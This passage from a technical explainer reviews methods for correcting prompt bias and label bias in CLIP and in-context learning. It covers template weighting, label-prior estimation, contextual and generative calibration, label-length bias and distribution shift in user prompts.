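Mehta and Harchaoui used ImageNet-Captions to test how much it helps to use better prompts. This dataset pairs some of ImageNet's labeled photographs with their Flickr captions, so the researchers could draw prompts from real label-caption pairs. They tested three small CLIP-style models on three random sets of 50 classes, with separate images for prompting and testing.

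With only a few prompts per class, the 18 standard templates, such as "a photo of a wolf", did better than real captions. The captions overtook them at about 10 per class and kept improving until about 100. The largest gain was almost 15 percentage points, for a ResNet-50 trained on the YFCC15M dataset. This fits the theory of the density route, in which more prompts reduce the sampling error but a bias remains.

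It is less clear how much of the gain came from removing prompt bias. The images and captions in YFCC15M also come from Flickr, so the real captions probably resembled that model's pre-training captions more than the templates did. The real captions may therefore have reduced the marginal mismatch too, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Most users also can't copy the method, because it needs captions for labeled images.

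A language model can write captions without any images. Mehta and Harchaoui had Llama 3 describe each class in five datasets, and accuracy leveled off at 20 to 60 prompts per class. On a dataset of textures, two of the models gained nearly 20 points in top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the five with the highest scores. On flowers, however, the template "a photo of a ..., a type of flower" often did better than Llama's descriptions. This may be because "dotted" gives CLIP little information without a description, while a flower's name is already specific and a description of its petals could fit several species.

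Each strategy makes its own assumption about the prompt distribution $\rho$:

| Prompts | Captions for each class under $\rho$ | When the prompt bias is zero or small |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | A few fixed sentences, equally weighted | Captions that name a class nearly always go with it, and other captions matter little |
| Llama 3's descriptions | What the language model writes about the class | The descriptions match how people caption images of the class |
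| Real captions | Captions of labeled images from the user's task | The classes are equally common in the evaluation |

All three use the same number of prompts for each class. If the classes in the user's test are unbalanced, as in the toy world, this causes bias even when the prompts are real captions.

### Weighting a pool of templates

A user can also give more weight to the templates that suit the task, instead of writing new captions. Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023) introduced an early version of this for CLIP in *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*. They collected 247 templates from earlier work and scored each one by how strongly its best-matching class fitted the user's unlabeled images. Without a correction, the highest-scoring templates for ImageNet included "a example of a person practicing", because words related to people tended to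 score highly regardless of the task.

They therefore subtracted each prompt's typical score. Write $z_p^y$ for template $p$ filled in with class $y$. The template's score over $N$ test images is

$$s_p=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_y\Big[\langle\alpha(x_n),\beta(z_p^y)\rangle-\tfrac12\big(E_{\text{pretrain}}(z_p^y)+E_{\text{test}}(z_p^y)\big)\Big].$$

$E_{\text{test}}$ is the prompt's average score on the test images. $E_{\text{pretrain}}$ should be the same average over the pre-training images, but OpenAI never released them, so Allingham and colleagues instead used 20,000 images from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images from the web. A softmax then turns the template scores into weights.

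Their tests on 16 datasets with a CLIP model show what the substitute images contributed:

| Templates and weights | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 247, equally weighted | 66.06% |
| Weighted, nothing subtracted | 66.92% |
| Weighted, test average subtracted | 67.00% |
| Weighted, LAION average subtracted | 67.42% |
| Weighted, both subtracted | 67.44% |
| Hand-picked for each dataset | 67.29% |

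Subtraction improves accuracy by only half a point, and nearly all of that gain comes from the LAION images. Keeping only the best templates raised average accuracy to 67.73%, but the researchers chose the cutoff by comparing accuracy on labeled data.

Subtracting a caption's average score mainly removes the advantage of vague captions. An ideal CLIP score is $\log R(x,z)$ plus a constant. Averaged over the pre-training images, $\log R$ is zero for a caption that fits every image equally well and negative for a more specific one. The subtraction doesn't supply the caption frequencies $Q_Z$ that the density route lacks, because $R$ has already been divided by the caption's frequency. LAION's captions could help to estimate $Q_Z$, but Allingham and colleagues used only its images.

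Reweighting templates doesn't remove prompt bias either. Each filled-in template names one class, so $g_\rho$ stays at 0 or 1 for that caption whatever its weight. The weights affect only the marginal mismatch, by changing how much each caption counts. A weight shared by all classes can't remove this mismatch, because "an aerial view of" is common in captions about airports and rare in captions about apples.

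Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CARPRT*, therefore give each template a separate weight for each class. They first let every template classify the unlabeled test images by itself. Then they compute

$$w'_{p,y}=\text{average of }\langle\alpha(x),\beta(z_p^y)\rangle\text{ over the images that template }p\text{ assigns to }y,$$

and a softmax over the templates turns these averages into weights for class $y$. With the same 247 templates and 11 datasets, average accuracy was 64.26% with equal weights, 65.13% with shared weights and 67.45% with class-specific weights. Every dataset gained, but the gain over shared weights ranged from 0.2 points on food and cars to 6.8 on pets.

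The comparison with shared weights is somewhat unfair, because Dong and colleagues left out the LAION step to keep all methods free of outside data. On pets, shared weights scored 82.4% in their tests, while Allingham and colleagues had reported 86.8% for the full method. The two papers' results for equal weights on that dataset also differ by 1.4 points, so their set-ups weren't identical. Averaging the new weights over classes is a better test of the main idea. This lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, which suggests that class-specific weights help.

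The weights still come from CLIP's own predictions, and nothing ensures that they match the caption frequencies in pre-training. They also add up to 1 within each class, so they can't correct a set of prompts that favors one class overall.

### Estimating a label prior from unlabeled images

CLIP may also favor some classes whichever templates the user chooses. For one CLIP model on ImageNet, the average predicted probability ranged from under 0.0005 for some classes to over 0.002 for others, although an even split would give each about 0.001. In *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to class frequencies in the pre-training data. They subtract $\ln\beta_y$ from the score of each class $y$, where $\beta_y$ is the frequency of that class in the data.

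Estimating $\beta$ seems to require pre-training images, but the researchers found a way around this. Let $s(x)$ be the vector of predicted class probabilities for image $x$. If the model is right about the pre-training distribution, its average prediction there equals the true class frequencies. Grouping the images by class gives

$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretrain}}[s(X)]=\sum_j\beta_j\,\mathbb{E}[s(X)\mid Y=j].$$

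The method can estimate the average for each class from the user's images if images of a class look the same there as in the pre-training data, which is the label-shift assumption. The user has no labels, so the method starts with the model's guesses, solves for $\beta$, corrects the guesses and repeats.

Suppose a model assigns the label "dog" an average probability of 0.9 on photographs of dogs and 0.3 on photographs of wolves. The equation for dogs is $\beta_{\text{dog}}=0.9\,\beta_{\text{dog}}+0.3\,\beta_{\text{wolf}}$, so dogs were three times as common as wolves in pre-training. A simpler method estimates $\beta$ as the average prediction on the user's images. On a balanced test set, that average is 0.6 for dogs and 0.4 for wolves, which implies a ratio of only 1.5, so the method corrects too little of the bias.

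In the 2024 experiments, this correction alone raised a CLIP model's average accuracy from 65.1% to 68.4% on ten datasets, and from 68.7% to 69.7% on ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues also combined it with a second classifier fitted to the unlabeled images. The combination averaged 70.9% on 11 datasets, compared with 69.3% with the simpler estimate of $\beta$. Using the true labels to estimate $\beta$ gave 71.9%, so wrong guesses lowered the average by about one point.

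The improvement is good evidence that real CLIP scores favor some classes, but it doesn't establish that $\beta$ measures how common those classes were in pre-training. An ideal contrastive score is already divided by $Q(z)$, which removes the frequency of the class's caption. If the user's images of each class looked like the pre-training images with that caption, the equation would return equal values of $\beta$ and the correction would have no effect. The method also subtracts $\ln\beta$ without adding back the class frequencies of the user's test set, which is right only if the test set is balanced.

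### Label bias in language models

Language models can favor certain answers too, and the first widely used correction needs only a meaningless input. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied GPT-3 and GPT-2. On a set of film reviews, reordering the same four examples could change the accuracy of a small GPT-3 model from 54% to 93%. They traced this instability to three biases:

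- Majority label bias is a preference for the answer that is most frequent among the prompt's examples.
- Recency bias is a preference for answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and then a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of reviews negative.
- Common token bias is a preference for words that are frequent in pre-training text. When sorting texts into 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

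*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) groups the first two as contextual biases and treats the third as intrinsic to the model. Majority label bias isn't always a mistake. If the examples are a fair sample of the user's task, a Bayesian learner should learn the label frequencies from them. The bias does harm when the examples are unbalanced but the test data are balanced.

Zhao and colleagues estimate the combined bias by replacing the query with "N/A" or another content-free input and reading off the label probabilities $p_{\text{cf}}(y)$. They then choose the label with the largest value of

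$$\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{cf}}(y)}.$$

Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label when the input is "N/A". In one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. With that prompt, a review with a 60% probability of being positive is classified as negative, because $0.60/0.618$ is less than $0.40/0.382$. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points, though on models that are now very old.

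"N/A" is rare in reviews, so the response to it may not reflect the model's typical bias. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) uses inputs that the model writes itself. It treats the problem as label shift, with the model wrong only about how common each label is. If $q$ is the user's true distribution, Bayes' rule gives

$$q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,p(y\mid x).$$

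The method estimates $p(y)$ by having the model continue the prompt with 100 new inputs and averaging its label predictions for them. This doesn't work for CLIP, because it can't generate images or captions.

A GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters showed good evidence of label shift. On average, it gave a random positive review a higher positive score than a random negative one over 95% of the time. But its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, barely reached 0.8, so the model ranked reviews well but put the threshold between positive and negative in the wrong place. Across 12 tasks and 12 models from 2023 or earlier, the correction improved F1 by up to 27 points, with the largest gain for the smallest model.

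If $q(y)$ is uniform, the formula divides $p(y\mid x)$ by $p(y)$, which gives the information density of the input and the label. In the Czech surname example, this turns odds of 10 to 4 for American into odds of 1 to 4. The new odds are right for a balanced test but wrong for one with the same mix of nationalities as the corpus.

### One threshold, several reference points

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) puts several calibration methods into a common form. With two labels, they predict "positive" when

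$$\log\frac{p(\text{positive}\mid x)}{p(\text{negative}\mid x)}>c,$$

and they differ in where the reference point $c$ comes from. Generative calibration fits the same form:

| Method | Source of the reference point $c$ |
|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | The log odds for a content-free input |
| Domain-context calibration | The log odds for random words from the task's own texts |
| Generative calibration | The average prediction on inputs the model generates |
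| Batch calibration | The average log odds over a batch of the user's test inputs |

None of these methods can repair a bad ranking, because a fixed threshold can't change which of two reviews has the higher log odds under a given prompt. They are also designed to balance the predictions, which can make a good classifier less accurate. Suppose 90 of 100 reviews are positive, with log odds spread evenly between 1 and 3, and the 10 negative ones have log odds between −3 and −1. A threshold of zero classifies every review correctly. Batch calibration would set the threshold at about 1.6 and misclassify 27 of the positive reviews.

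Recent comparisons on common benchmarks favor methods that use real inputs. *RBCorr* (2026) reports that batch calibration generally improved the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B more than contextual calibration did. The paper's own correction did best on questions with two or three choices, and batch calibration did best on those with four.

Calibration can also fail badly when labels are several tokens long. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on eight datasets with labels such as "card delivery estimate". Applying contextual calibration to whole labels lowered the average F1 score from 54.2 to 15.4. This happens because a long label has a tiny probability after a content-free input, and dividing by that probability greatly inflates the label's score.

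Errors in the denominator multiply across a label's tokens, so length does not cancel, even though the label is equally long in the numerator and the denominator. If "N/A" makes every label token five times less probable than it should be, the score of a one-token label is five times too high and that of a three-token label is 125 times too high. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense replace each probability with the geometric mean over the label's tokens, so both scores are five times too high. This raised the average F1 score to 63.5. The method did worse than no calibration on two datasets with few classes, where the five examples in the prompt already showed every label.

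*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that these methods also usually need a fixed list of possible answers, and that some need a batch of test inputs. These requirements exclude most of what people now ask language models to do. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* tested a similar correction during text generation, in models that fill in the words of an answer over several passes. The correction repaired only 4 of 96 test conditions.

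### How much real prompts shift

A correction that suits one set of prompts may not suit another. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares prompts from different months, user groups and places in WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models. Its main measure, MAUVE, is near 1 when two collections of text are alike and near 0 when they are very different.

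To measure the effect on performance, they fine-tuned three open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts and answers from one source and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged whether each model or its "oracle" gave the better answer. The oracle was the same base model fine-tuned on data from the same source as the test prompts.

| What differs | Average MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
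|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random splits of the data had an average MAUVE of 0.96, so the shifts are real. Seegmiller and Preum summarize the harm as an average loss of 73%, which is the share of comparisons that the shifted model lost. It is not a drop in accuracy, since an answer can be good and still lose to a slightly better one.

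The size of the measured shift also predicts the loss poorly. Of the three kinds of shift, the one between user groups had the most similar prompts, yet the models lost about twice as often as with shifts over time. The design of the comparisons probably explains part of this difference. In the time comparison, the oracle trained on data from all months up to the test month, including the months used to train the other model, so the two had similar training. In the user-group comparison, some heavy users sent the same template repeatedly, so the oracle may have trained on near copies of the test prompts.

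This study measures the gap between fine-tuning prompts and later prompts. The gap between pre-training text and prompts is harder to measure, because outsiders rarely have the text. But the results suggest that a calibration needs rechecking when the users or their requests change.

Examples in a prompt can also come from the wrong distribution. *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification* reports significantly lower accuracy when the examples and the test texts differ in subject area or dialect, or when the test texts are adversarial. Adding more such examples lowered accuracy further. This fits the distinction between sampling error and bias, since more samples from the wrong distribution make a wrong answer more confident. With six families of open models, prompts that described the target texts but contained no examples did about as well as prompts with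 examples from the right distribution.

Biased examples affect generated data too. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, had four open models write new rows for tables such as census records. They describe the output roughly as a mixture,

$$D_{\text{output}}\approx(1-\alpha_k)\,D_0+\alpha_k\,\Phi(D_{\text{prompt}}),$$

where $D_0$ is what the model writes with no examples, $\Phi$ is the model's imitation of the prompt's examples, and $\alpha_k$ is the influence of $k$ examples. They use the formula as a conceptual guide and don't estimate $\alpha_k$. When they skewed the examples against one group, the skew carried over into the output. Cleaning up the examples and instructing the model to be fair reduced the disparities. But even when the groups had equal overall rates, other correlations planted in the examples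 survived.

### What outside data has to supply

The corrections reach different errors, and each one needs a further assumption to work:

| Method | Substitute for the missing data | Error it can reduce | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions by Llama 3 | The language model's knowledge of each class | Prompt bias | The descriptions resemble real captions |
| Allingham and colleagues | LAION images and test images | Part of the marginal mismatch | High scores identify suitable templates |
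| Dong and colleagues | Test images | Part of the marginal mismatch within each class | CLIP's first guesses are mostly right |
| Zhu and colleagues | Test images | Label bias | Images of a class look the same in pre-training and in the test, and the test is balanced |
| Contextual calibration | Content-free inputs | Label bias | "N/A" reveals the typical bias, and the test is balanced |
| Generative calibration | Inputs the model writes | Label bias | The model ranks inputs well, and the test is balanced |

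No method can identify prompt bias from unlabeled data alone. In the toy world, the share of wolves among animals captioned "an animal in the snow" could be 20% or 30%. The photographs, captions and CLIP scores would be the same either way, so we would need labels to know which share is correct. Residual dependence can't be identified from unlabeled data alone either.

Label bias is only slightly easier to identify. If a model calls 70% of the reviews positive, the model may be biased, or 70% of the reviews may be positive. The label-shift assumption can in principle distinguish these cases, because it implies that the scores are a mixture of two known patterns. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* reports trying to estimate the true label frequencies this way from unlabeled test inputs. The estimates were so unstable that they often made accuracy worse than no calibration, so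 the method instead assumes that all labels are equally frequent.

A small labeled sample would solve this problem. Labeling 100 randomly chosen reviews is enough to estimate the share of positive ones with a standard error of at most five percentage points. The user could also set the threshold directly from the labels. For one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, moving it from 0.5 to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy. If the labeled examples are captioned images, they can also reveal prompt bias.

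However, labels don't show how common each caption was in pre-training, so correcting for marginal mismatch requires different data. The developer could publish a random sample of the pre-training captions, or just their estimated frequencies. Otherwise the user has to rely on a public collection such as LAION and can't check how closely it matches the original.
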